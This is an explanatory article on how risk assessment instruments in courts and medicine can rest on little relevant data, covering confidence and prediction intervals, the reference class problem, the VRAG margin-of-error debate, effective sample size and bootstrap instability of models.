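# Telling decision-makers that a risk prediction rests on little relevant data

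## What does it mean for a prediction to rest on little relevant data?

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring rule or statistical model that uses facts about a person to estimate the risk, or probability, of an outcome such as rearrest. Its developers collect records of people whose outcomes they already know, work out which facts went together with the outcome, and write a rule that others can apply to new people. Doctors use such rules to estimate a patient's chance of cancer or a heart attack. In the United States, judges use them to make bail and sentencing decisions, and parole boards use them to decide on early release.

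At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release someone before trial. The risk assessment instrument typically uses prior convictions and earlier failures to appear in court, and its estimate describes people with similar records, as Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*. The prosecution and the defence have to supply anything else that might make this defendant more or less dangerous than those people. Some judges get a percentage, while others get only a label such as "high risk", which Moore and colleagues dislike, partly because mock jurors greatly overestimate the probability it stands for. In either form the output is advice, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age* says such systems should supply an average or baseline recommendation.

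A percentage is more informative than a label, but a judge cannot tell from the percentage alone how many past cases it is based on. That number can differ enormously between two people with the same percentage.

### Two defendants at 30%

Take two invented defendants, A and B. The instrument gives each of them a 30% chance of rearrest. The data contain 1,000 people with much the same record as A, and police rearrested 300 of them. They contain only 10 people like B, with 3 rearrests. (Real instruments seldom work by plain counting, but the contrast is easiest to see that way.)

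Suppose the true long-run rearrest rate among people like B is exactly 30%. About three in ten random samples of ten such people will still contain either at most one rearrest or at least five, giving an estimate of 10% or less, or of 50% or more. With samples of 1,000, the estimate will rarely be off by more than three percentage points. A single additional case also changes an estimate more when there is little data. Adding an eleventh person like B who was rearrested raises B's figure from 30% to 36%, while one more rearrest among the people like A raises A's figure only from 30.0% to 30.1%.

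Statisticians usually express this difference with a confidence interval, a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval is about 27–33% for A and 11–60% for B. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. B's interval describes the rearrest rate among people like B, not whether B will be rearrested. The data behind B's figure are compatible with a true rate of 50%, whereas the data behind A's almost rule it out.

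### Kinds of uncertainty

A's outcome is also uncertain. Of the 1,000 people like A, 700 had no rearrest, and nothing in A's record shows which group A will join. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if someone knew the true rate for such people. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk figure itself, and more data, better data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates it with the weather. A forecaster who knows only past years' temperatures for the date can reduce the epistemic uncertainty by looking at today's temperature, but the uncertainty about the overnight wind is aleatoric and remains. If people like A and people like B both have a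 true rate of 30%, the aleatoric uncertainty is the same for both defendants, but they differ in how well anyone knows that rate.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, sort the sources of epistemic uncertainty into three. Sampling uncertainty, which they call estimation uncertainty, comes from having a limited number of training cases; another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different figure. Model uncertainty comes from the developers' choices of variables, method and model form. Applicability uncertainty is doubt about whether the people and measurements used to build the model resemble those it is applied to. Cen and Raghavan give the example of an instrument trained on American data, which may do badly in Britain. It may also do badly in America a few years later. Moore and colleagues mention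 new diversion programmes, which can lower the risk that some defendants pose, so an instrument trained on older data will overestimate it.

An ordinary confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty. It is calculated as if the model were correct and the training population were the right one. So B's interval of 11–60%, though wide, still omits other sources of uncertainty, and A's narrow interval of 27–33% could be far from the true risk if the 1,000 people lived in a state with different policing.

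Barreñada and colleagues used ovarian tumours to test how much the interval can miss. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven and estimated each one's risk of cancer with many different models. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining or handling the data and 3 hospitals as the source of training patients, which makes 594 scenarios. Drawing 100 random training samples for each scenario gave them 59,400 models at each sample size. For each patient, they recorded the range that held the middle 95% of the estimates and the share of models that disagreed with the majority on whether the risk reached 10%, a common threshold for decisions about such tumours. The table gives averages over the patients.

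| Training patients | Range, sampling uncertainty only | Models that disagree | Range, all three kinds | Models that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 6% | 46 points | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 2% | 41 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 1% | 39 points | 11% |

Including more patients nearly eliminated the sampling uncertainty but barely reduced the other uncertainty. For one patient, the risk estimates covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

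These sizes do not apply to rearrest. The large training sets were synthetic copies of real records, and cancer was common in the data (37% of tumours), which widens the ranges. The totals also depend on which variations the researchers chose to try. For example, they kept the same six predictors throughout, and they believe that on balance they understated the uncertainty. The mechanism still applies, so a developer who adds ten thousand more cases from the same place, processed in the same way, has addressed only one of the three sources of doubt.

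### Why a good model does not settle the matter

One answer is that the instrument has passed its tests. A common test is calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) defines an instrument as calibrated if, among all the people who receive a given score, the proportion with the outcome equals that score. For example, three in ten of the people who score 30% should be rearrested.

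The example of A and B shows how little this guarantees for one person. Suppose the true rate among people like B is 60%, twice the predicted 30%. If we check the instrument on 1,000 new people like A and 10 new people like B, all with a score of 30%, we would expect about 300 rearrests in the first group and 6 in the second. That is 306 among 1,010 people, or 30.3%, so the instrument passes. It would also pass if the true rate for people like B were zero, since the expected overall rate would then be about 29.7%.

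Checking calibration separately within groups does not solve the problem, because B belongs to many groups at once, and good calibration in one of them does not establish how reliable the score is for B. Hu shows that any predictor that makes mistakes is miscalibrated in some group, since one can always define a group that contains exactly the people it got wrong. Hu uses this argument against the fairness claim that calibration by race or sex makes a score "mean the same thing" whoever receives it, but it also applies to B's score.

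Accuracy has the same limitation. As Cen and Raghavan stress, it is an average, and an average can be excellent even when a few people fare badly. In the ovarian study, the models were good at ranking patients with cancer above patients without it in all six settings in the table. Their average performance on this measure was practically the same in every setting, including those where individual estimates varied by 40 points.

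Barreñada and colleagues argue that doctors are still justified in using such a model if it improves results across all patients. Cen and Raghavan ask for more when a decision can seriously harm one person, as denying bail can. They argue that the decision-maker should not presume that the rule fits this person, and should take more care to rule out a misfit the worse the possible harm. The two positions are compatible, because a court system can have good reason to adopt an instrument even if a judge has good reason to distrust its prediction for B.

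### Which people count as similar?

Who counts as "people like B" is partly a choice. Suppose B is a woman of 58 with two recent convictions for burglary. Women in their fifties might have a rearrest rate of 8%, people with two recent burglary convictions a rate of 45%, and the ten women who fit both descriptions a rate of 30%. Each group is a reference class, a group of past cases used for comparison, and each would give a different estimate of her risk. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach called this ambiguity the problem of the reference class.

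Sparse data are hard to avoid because each fact used to narrow the comparison group makes the comparison more apt but the group smaller. Cen and Raghavan describe a data scientist who adds a patient's height and weight at every earlier age to a model that predicts from the most similar past patients. With each added detail, fewer past patients match. A complete description would fit only the person whose outcome is being predicted, leaving no known outcomes to predict from.

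Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. Many regard it as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of it also arise for the main rival views. Barreñada and colleagues state that truly individual risks do not exist. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things that people construct, and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. A court can leave this open because, whether or not B has one true risk, somebody chose the variables that put her in a group of ten, and other variables would have given her a different figure based on a different amount of data.

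### The weight of evidence

A and B differ in what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguished weight, which is the total amount of relevant evidence, from probability, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. A new relevant fact may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight, and so gives "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

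Keynes compares two urns of black and white balls. A person knows that half the balls in the first urn are white, but doesn't know the proportions in the second, where each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but that figure has more weight for the first because the mixture is known.

He added that the argument for a conclusion has the same weight as the argument for its opposite. This is easy to forget in a courtroom. B's 30% chance of rearrest and her 70% chance of avoiding it rest on the same data, so if those data are scarce, the scarcity alone is not evidence that she is either dangerous or safe.

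More evidence usually narrows a confidence interval, so the interval is often a useful measure of weight. But Keynes warned against treating margin of error and weight as the same thing. Suppose the evidence leaves a quantity at 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with the low values more likely, and then new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The margin of error has grown even though there is more evidence. Something similar could happen to B if a researcher discovered that her ten comparison cases were a mixture of two very different kinds of people.

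Keynes had no general scale for weight. He held that we often cannot compare the weights of two arguments whose evidence does not overlap, as is the case with A and B. A count of cases is a rough substitute. Nearly a century later Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, still found no generally accepted way to measure weight. He defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure it by the imprecision of the probability. Keynes was also unsure that the idea had "much practical significance". He thought it plausible that weight should affect what people do, but found it hard to think of a clear example.

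### Unusual histories

In court, risk predictions rest on little relevant data mostly when the defendant has an unusual history, and a history can be unusual in different ways.

A person's recorded facts may form a rare combination. For example, a man might be arrested for the first time at 61 and then four more times within the year. Many people share his age or his number of recent arrests, but hardly anyone shares both. An instrument that adds points for age and recent arrests will still produce a score for him, but its developers have had almost no opportunity to check whether that score is right for people like him.

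A defendant may also belong to a group that is scarce in the data, perhaps because few of its members came before the courts that supplied the records. Cen and Raghavan give a medical example, in which a condition occurs only once in a large general dataset. Most methods fit a model by making its average error small, and one patient's error barely changes the average, so the model can be badly wrong about that condition and still perform well overall.

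The hardest case is one in which the record omits part of a person's history. Suppose a defendant has three convictions abroad and the court's database contains only domestic ones. He looks like thousands of other people with no record, so the count of similar cases is large and the interval is narrow, but his predicted risk may be far too low. An omission can also hurt the defendant, for example if the database has no field for a treatment programme he has completed. Cen and Raghavan use the term partial observability for situations in which two types of people look identical in the data and the model treats both as the type it fits well. For this reason they reject the common belief that exceptions are just people whom the training data represent poorly. Software that searches for cases unlike its data uses only recorded features, so it will miss this defendant.

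Moore and colleagues discuss unusual criminal records in a short passage near the end of an opinion piece, which grew out of a response to a request for information from the National Institute of Justice. When a defendant's record is unusual and the training data include hardly anyone like him, they want the system to report that its output is less certain. If a prediction is highly unusual or people struggle to justify it, they think the court should not count it as evidence for or against the defendant, and the developers should be told. The piece tests none of these proposals. Its wording covers rare combinations of characteristics and groups that are scarce in the data, but it would miss convictions abroad. For those, the judge depends on the lawyers, who Moore and colleagues think should present what the system did not consider. They do not explain how to produce the warning, and they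 describe both calculating a prediction's confidence level and communicating uncertainty to the decision-maker as active areas of research.

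## Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

The confidence intervals for A and B describe rearrest rates in groups of people, but a judge has to decide about one person. That complicates using the intervals to tell the judge how well supported each estimated risk is, even though B's is much wider than A's. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to calculate margins of error for individuals with two widely used instruments for predicting violence. The margins were so wide that they called the individual results "virtually meaningless". Psychologists and statisticians argued about this for years, mostly because the two sides had different quantities in mind.

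### The intervals of 2007

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, is a 12-item instrument that sorts people into nine categories of increasing risk. Its developers worked with patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. The published data cover 618 people, of whom 192 committed another violent act during a follow-up of up to ten years. The other instrument, Static-99, has ten items and is used mainly to predict sexual violence. Its data cover 1,086 people in seven categories.

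Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated two 95% intervals for each category, one for the group and one for an individual in it. These are their results for the VRAG.

| Category | People | Violent again | Group interval | Individual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 4 | 111 | 17% | 11–25% | 1–86% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
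| 6 | 96 | 44% | 34–54% | 4–93% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The group intervals were about 20 percentage points wide on average for the VRAG and 13 for Static-99. Many neighbouring intervals overlapped, so the three psychologists recognised only three distinct levels of risk on the VRAG and two on Static-99. The individual intervals were about 85 points wide on both instruments. They all overlapped, so on these figures nobody could say that a person in category 9 was more dangerous than a person in category 1.

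### What happens when n is 1

Both kinds of interval come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a proportion p of n people reoffended, the ends of the 95% interval are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96. (A higher level of confidence needs a larger z.) As n grows, every term except the first p and the 1 shrinks towards zero, and the interval closes in on p.

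Hart, Michie and Cooke used the formula in the normal way for the group intervals, setting n to the number of people in the category. For the individual intervals, they kept the same p but set n to 1. They admitted that this was ad hoc and said no standard method would work for these instruments.

For someone with an estimated risk of 30%, the top of the fraction is 0.30 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.21 + 0.96), which is 2.22 ± 2.12. The bottom is 4.84, so the interval runs from about 2% to about 90%.

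Defendants A and B both get this interval, although A's figure rests on 1,000 cases and B's on 10, because setting n to 1 removes the only difference between them. With the real numbers of cases, the same formula gives 27–33% for A and 11–60% for B. In the VRAG table, the narrowest individual intervals, at 79 points, belong to categories 1 and 9, even though these contain the fewest people. They are narrow because the observed rates happen to be 0% and 100%, and the formula gives its widest intervals near 50%.

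Hart, Michie and Cooke explained their method with a card game. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Their formula gives an interval of 74–76% for 10,000 deals and 12–99% for a single deal. They concluded correctly that the player can't be confident of winning or losing one deal. But the player knows what is in the deck, so the 75% is not in doubt and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Dawid (2014) adds in *On Individual Risk* that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and that no confidence interval usefully describes that.

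### The first replies

Mossman and Sellke (2007), a psychiatrist and a statistician, published the earliest objection in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*. They asked what "individual risk" could mean if all anyone knows about a person is his category. In their view, the individual intervals "pile nonsense on top of meaninglessness", because the proportion was estimated from n people and the formula is meaningless with 1 in place of n. They accepted the group intervals as standard, and argued from decision theory that an uncertain estimate can still guide a choice.

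Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain what goes wrong when the formula is applied to one person. A sample of one cannot have a 30% reoffending rate, because the person either reoffends or doesn't. The formula can therefore give only two intervals: 0–79% if he does not reoffend and 21–100% if he does. If the true rate is 20%, the second interval misses it, so this "95%" interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time. A smaller n in the formula also just means less data about the group, so the interval is still for the group's rate.

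In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) accepted some of this criticism but said they had been forced into their approach. They wrote that if the developers had built their instruments with logistic regression or survival analysis, as they should have, anyone could have calculated proper intervals for individuals. They also thought their conclusion still held, because the individual margins of error must be large, unknown or incalculable, and none of these is acceptable for a test used in court.

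A year later, VRAG developers Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008) joined the debate with *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* They said the precision of an individual score should be measured by the standard error of measurement, which describes how much a person's score would vary if assessors scored him repeatedly. By that measure, a VRAG score has less than a 5% chance of being wrong by more than one category. They also accused Hart and his colleagues of confusing precision with accuracy, and cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related instrument, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, in which the scores predicted violence well.

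These are good reasons to think that the VRAG ranks people usefully, though Imrey and Dawid mention a later analysis that found signs of authorship bias in such evaluations. Neither reply helps with sparse data. Even if every assessor put a man in category 9 every time, the rate for that category would still come from nine people. The authors responded, correctly on this narrow point, that they had put intervals around the probabilities, not the scores, and that imprecise group data limit how accurate any individual prediction can be.

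### A rate and an outcome

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate two kinds of interval. A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the rearrest rate among people like B, while a prediction interval gives a range for the next observation, such as what B herself will do. Imrey and Dawid point out that four times as much data makes a confidence interval about half as wide but leaves a prediction interval almost unchanged.

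Cooke and Michie illustrated prediction intervals in a later article by estimating men's weight from their height. A man whose estimated weight is 80 kg might weigh from 60 to 100 kg. The width of this interval is proportional to the square root of 1 + 1/n + d, where n is the number of men measured and d is larger for heights far from the average. More data shrink 1/n and d towards zero, but the 1 stays because it represents the differences in weight between men of the same height. Without the 1, the formula gives the confidence interval for the average weight of men of that height.

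They then applied this formula to 255 offenders with scores on a psychopathy checklist, and again got intervals that covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Imrey and Dawid reject the calculation. It makes sense to ask how far a man's weight might be from the estimate because weights spread out around an average, but reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome and has no such spread.

Hanson, one of the developers of Static-99, and Howard pointed out in 2010 that a single outcome can only be 0 or 1. If a person's risk is between 5% and 95%, an interval that captures the outcome 95% of the time must include both values, so it runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the instrument or the amount of data behind it. They imagined a test that divides offenders with certainty into a group with a 94% risk and a group with a 6% risk. Such a test would transform the prison system, but its intervals for individuals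 would overlap completely. The same would be true of a psychologist who rates people as low, moderate or high risk without using numbers, unless "low" always meant below 5% and "high" always meant above 95%.

Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, retold the VRAG data as a story about two sisters who bet on whether pennies drawn from nine jars come from the Denver mint. The draws from each jar match the numbers in a VRAG category. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, 19 of them Denver pennies, one sister would pay up to 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. She is unsure what proportion of the jar's pennies are from Denver and can put an interval around it. But the ticket's price is one number, and she has no use for an interval around whether the next penny is from Denver. Mossman thinks courts are in her position, since American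 laws on confining sex offenders ask whether a person is "likely" to offend again. That question is about a probability and doesn't require anyone to foresee the outcome.

The story also shows why a probability alone is a poor guide to how much data there is. By the same sister's method, a ticket on rearrest would cost 30 cents for A and 32 cents for B. These prices don't show a judge that B's is based on ten cases. For that, the judge needs the interval for the rate.

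### Ninety sex offenders

In 2013, Hart and Cooke used the method they had told the developers to use, logistic regression. It is a standard way of estimating a probability from several facts at once, and it gives a confidence interval for each combination of facts. Their data covered 90 Canadian sex offenders followed for an average of 4.2 years, 16 of whom had a new investigation, charge or conviction for a sexual offence. They fitted a model with four predictors and used it to divide the men into a high-risk third and a lower-risk two-thirds.

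The intervals for the two groups were wide and barely overlapped. The intervals for individual men were much wider and overlapped almost completely, even for men in different groups. Hart and Cooke concluded that such instruments cannot estimate a person's risk "with any reasonable degree of precision or certainty". Mossman cites two authors who, because of this argument, advised forensic psychologists not to report individual risk estimates.

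This time Hart and Cooke used the right formula, but Imrey and Dawid disagree with them about what it measured. The intervals were confidence intervals for the reoffending rate among men with the same scores, and they were wide because Hart and Cooke had fitted four predictors to data on 90 men, only 16 of whom reoffended. If the software counts each man 10, 100 or 1,000 times, as if there were that many more men like him, the intervals narrow, which they would not do if they measured how unpredictable one man is.

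Hart and Cooke had found a real problem, but it came from their small sample. An instrument built on 16 reoffenders gives poorly supported estimates, and their individual intervals showed this. If the 2007 intervals had worked the same way, they would have distinguished A from B.

### Does a person have a true risk?

"Individual risk" could also mean a person's own tendency to reoffend, which might differ from other people's even when their scores are the same. Imrey and Dawid distinguish this from the "individualized" risk that an instrument produces, which is a group's rate applied to one of its members. They show that ordinary follow-up data contain no information about how much this tendency varies among people in the same category.

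Suppose that 60% of the people in some category reoffend. Each of them might have a 60% risk, or 60% of them might be certain to reoffend while the other 40% never will. In either case, if we pick two people at random, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. A larger sample wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because each person still contributes only one outcome. Researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court cannot repeatedly release a defendant to see how often he reoffends.

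The margin of error around a person's own risk is therefore, at least without further assumptions, "incalculable", the last option in the reply by Hart and colleagues. But this applies just as much to a psychiatrist's opinion, so it gives a court no reason to prefer the psychiatrist to the instrument.

Dawid asks whether a person has a true risk at all, since different reference classes give different figures. In his partial solution, a forecaster gives a probability for each person in an endless series, always using the same kind of information. We can test the forecasts by using that information to pick out any subset of people and comparing the average forecast with the proportion who had the outcome. Dawid reports a theorem that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must become practically identical as the series goes on. In this sense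 each person has a correct risk, but it depends on the information used, and usually nobody can calculate it. If the information is only the VRAG category, the correct figure is the category's true reoffending rate. It may be quite different for a court that also knows about a defendant's three convictions abroad.

### An interval that a court could use

The useful interval for a court is the confidence interval for the rate among people with the same score or the same recorded facts. It makes sense whether or not each of them has a true risk of their own. Hanson and Howard recommend reporting the interval for the group that the person most resembles, together with a separate judgement of how well the group fits that person. This interval is easy to calculate for an instrument that adds up points. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes an interval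 for each total score and uses its width to measure epistemic uncertainty. One option it gives is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more cautious than Wilson's and runs from about 7% to 65% for B.

A narrow interval gives a precise estimate of the group's rate, but risk can still vary widely within the group. Hanson and Howard give the example of a bin of coins from two machines, one making coins that land heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. After 10,000 flips of coins from the bin, the interval for the rate of heads is about 49–51%, but no coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Imrey and Dawid warn that intervals also tend to be too narrow when developers calculate them from the same data they used to choose and weight the items. Such errors are hard to catch afterwards. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, a 2026 paper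 on risk intervals in medicine, notes that nobody observes a patient's true probability, so researchers generally cannot check directly, outside simulations, whether such intervals contain it.

A statistical model can also make an interval narrow where there are hardly any similar cases. Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression to all nine VRAG categories together, assuming that risk rises in a regular way from one to the next. The VRAG then had five distinct levels of risk instead of three by the overlap test of 2007, and the same approach gave Static-99 four instead of two. The interval for category 1 shrank from 0–26% to 2–6%, and the one for category 9 from 70–100% to 76–89%. The assumption is plausible, and it allows data on the 609 people in the other categories to inform the estimate for category 9. But a judge who saw only 76–89% would not know that the data contained just nine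 people in that category.

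## How many similar cases stand behind a prediction?

The VRAG's highest category had nine people in it, but Imrey and Dawid's model also used data on the other categories, which made the interval for those nine about as narrow as if there had been more than 100 of them. The number of people most like a defendant can therefore be a poor guide to how precise his estimated risk is. Statisticians can calculate that precision for one person and express it as a number of similar cases.

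### Counting people with the same score

With an instrument that adds up points, counting is enough. For each total score, the developers can list how many people in their data had that score and how many of them were rearrested.

A proportion p among n people has a variance of p(1−p)/n, which measures how much the proportion would vary from one random sample to another. Its square root is the standard error. At 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 people, as with defendant A, and about 14 points for 10 people, as with defendant B.

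But two people can reach the same score in different ways. The man who was first arrested at 61, and then four more times within the year, may share his score with hundreds of people, most of them younger and with longer records. Counting by score treats them all as similar to him. A stricter count would include only people who share all his recorded facts, and there may be none.

### Learning from people who differ

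Logistic regression also uses data on people who differ from the defendant. It expresses risk as odds, so 25% becomes 1 to 3. In its simplest form, each fact about a person multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the software estimates these factors from everyone in the data. Suppose the instrument uses only two facts about the defendant and was trained on the following invented data.

| Group | People | With a rearrest | Rate | Odds |
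|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or younger, few recent arrests | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Over 60, few recent arrests | 320 | 40 | 12.5% | 1 to 7 |
| 60 or younger, many recent arrests | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Over 60, many recent arrests | 0 | | | |

Among people with few recent arrests, being over 60 multiplies the odds by 3/7. Among younger people, having many recent arrests multiplies them by 3. The data contain nobody like the man, but the model applies both factors to him, so his odds are 1/3 × 3/7 × 3 = 3/7, a risk of 30%.

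To find out how uncertain the figure is, statisticians use the natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds. The variance of a group's log odds is roughly one divided by the number of people with a rearrest, plus one divided by the number without. The man's log odds combine those of the three groups, so the variances add up:

$$s^2 \approx \frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{3000}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{280}+\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200} \approx 0.04$$

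His standard error on the log-odds scale, s, is therefore 0.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/40, because only 40 older people in the data were rearrested. A risk of 30% corresponds to log odds of −0.85. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to probabilities gives a 95% interval of 22–39%.

Real instruments use more facts, and the software calculates s with the formula s² = x C xᵀ. The list of the person's facts is x, and C is a table showing how uncertain each estimated effect is and how the errors in different effects are correlated.

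### The effective sample size

Few judges could interpret a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds scale. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) convert it into a number of people. The effective sample size is the number of people exactly like the person being assessed, all with known outcomes, who would be needed to give an equally precise estimate.

The derivation takes two steps. First, they need the variance of the predicted risk itself. A small change in the log odds changes the probability by about p(1−p) times as much, so the variance of the predicted risk is roughly [p(1−p)]²s². They then set this equal to p(1−p)/n, the variance of a proportion among n people, and solve for n:

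$$[p(1-p)]^2 s^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{1}{p(1-p)\,s^2}$$

For the man, the effective sample size n is 1/(0.21 × 0.04), or about 119. If the developers had only a twentieth of the data, with the same rates (50 rearrests among 200 people, 2 among 16 and 10 among 20), the model would still give him a 30% risk. But s would rise to about 0.9, n would fall to about 6 and the interval would widen to 7–71%.

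The number 119 describes the prediction's precision, not a number of actual people. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is "effectively based on" a given number of people like them, but experiments are needed to find out how readers interpret this. In the man's case, the statement would be easy to misunderstand because the data contain no people like him.

The formula also gives very large numbers when the estimated risk is close to 0% or 100%, because p(1−p) is tiny. With s at 0.5, the effective sample size is 19 for a risk of 30% but about 400 for a risk of 1%. An instrument that predicts something rare, such as a violent offence before trial, could report large effective sample sizes for most defendants simply because their estimated risks are low. Effective sample sizes are easiest to compare between people with similar estimated risks.

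### Heart attack patients in shock

Thomassen and colleagues tested the measure on records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. They first used 1,214 patients, of whom 76 died within 30 days. Only 28 were in shock when they reached hospital, and shock strongly predicts death. In a logistic regression that used age and shock, the effective sample sizes for these 28 patients ranged from 22 to 56. A doctor who told one of them that the prediction came from a study of 1,214 people would be correct, but would give the wrong impression of how much information the study provided about patients in shock.

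When Thomassen and colleagues left shock out of the model, the effective sample sizes of those 28 patients rose dramatically. The model now treated them like anyone else of their age, which is the reference class problem again. Their predictions became more precise but worse, because they no longer took into account the most important fact about these patients. A developer could raise an instrument's lowest effective sample sizes by removing a rare but important fact, so a court should not take a higher number as proof of a better instrument. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen and colleagues call it debatable whether the numbers can be compared between models.

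More data helped some patients more than others. When two models were fitted to data from 23,034 American patients in the trial, five patients still had effective sample sizes below 30 in the model with 7 predictors, and sixteen did in the model with 15. Each extra predictor gives the model more to estimate from the same patients. In ordinary linear regression, the harmonic mean of the effective sample sizes in the training data exactly equals the number of people divided by the number of quantities the model estimates.

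### Rebuilding the model many times

The formula for s treats the list of variables as fixed. If the developers tried 30 variables and kept the 8 that worked best, another sample might have led them to keep a different 8, and the formula does not account for this. Many machine learning methods have no such formula.

The ideal check would be to collect hundreds of new samples from the same population, build a model from each and compare the predictions for one person. Bootstrapping imitates this using only the data that the developers already have. The procedure that Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend works as follows:

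1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of everyone in the training data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the training data, putting each record back before drawing the next. Some people will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original development, including the choice of variables.
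4. Use the new model to predict the risk of everyone in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times, then look at how much each person's predictions vary.

The middle 95% of the rebuilt models' predictions for a person serves as an interval for that person. Riley and Collins also draw a "prediction instability plot", with the original prediction on the horizontal axis and the rebuilt models' predictions on the vertical axis, so each person appears as a column of dots. If the model is stable, the dots lie close to the diagonal. A tall column means that the person's predicted risk depends heavily on who happened to be in the sample.

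Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, did this for two models of death after a heart attack, one built from all 40,830 patients in GUSTO-I and the other from a random 500. For a patient with an original estimate of 20%, predictions ranged from about 15% to 25% with the large dataset and from about 0% to 80% with the small one. The usual performance test did not reveal this difference. It compares patients who died with patients who survived, one pair at a time, and measures how often the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. The model built from 40,830 patients got 80% of the pairs right, and the model built from 500 got 82%.

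In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, a later article for doctors, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show the two models' risk estimates for the same five patients. The small model estimates one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval of about 8–58%. They argue that such a model could not inform decisions for some patients.

Instability also depends on the method and its settings. Riley and Collins built a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, from 752 patients. With the software's default settings, a patient whose original estimate was 10% could receive estimates between 0% and 50% from the rebuilt models. Limiting each tree to three levels of questions made the forest about as stable as a regression.

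A bootstrap can only reuse the people in the training data. If that sample is small and unrepresentative, the spread of predictions may be too narrow. No resample of the invented data will contain a man over 60 with many recent arrests, so rebuilding the model never tests its prediction against anyone like him.

### Effective sample sizes for machine learning

Researchers can also use bootstrapping to calculate an effective sample size without a formula for s. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) divide p(1−p) by the variance of the person's predictions across the rebuilt models. This method works for any model that estimates the risk of a yes-or-no outcome.

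A court or hospital would not normally have the training data, so it could not rebuild the models for each new person. Thomassen and colleagues propose that developers rebuild them once and supply all the rebuilt models with the main one. The software would then run every model on each new person and calculate the variance from the results.

Researchers trained five kinds of model on data from 23,034 American heart attack patients, with the same 15 predictors available to each model, and calculated an effective sample size for every patient.

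| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

(An elastic net is a regression that pulls its estimated effects towards zero. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.)

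All five models ranked patients about equally well when tested on patients from outside the United States. But in the random forest, half the patients had an effective sample size of 4 or less, despite a training set of 23,034. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that developers could start by withholding any prediction with an effective sample size below 10. That rule would withhold this random forest's predictions for more than three-quarters of the patients.

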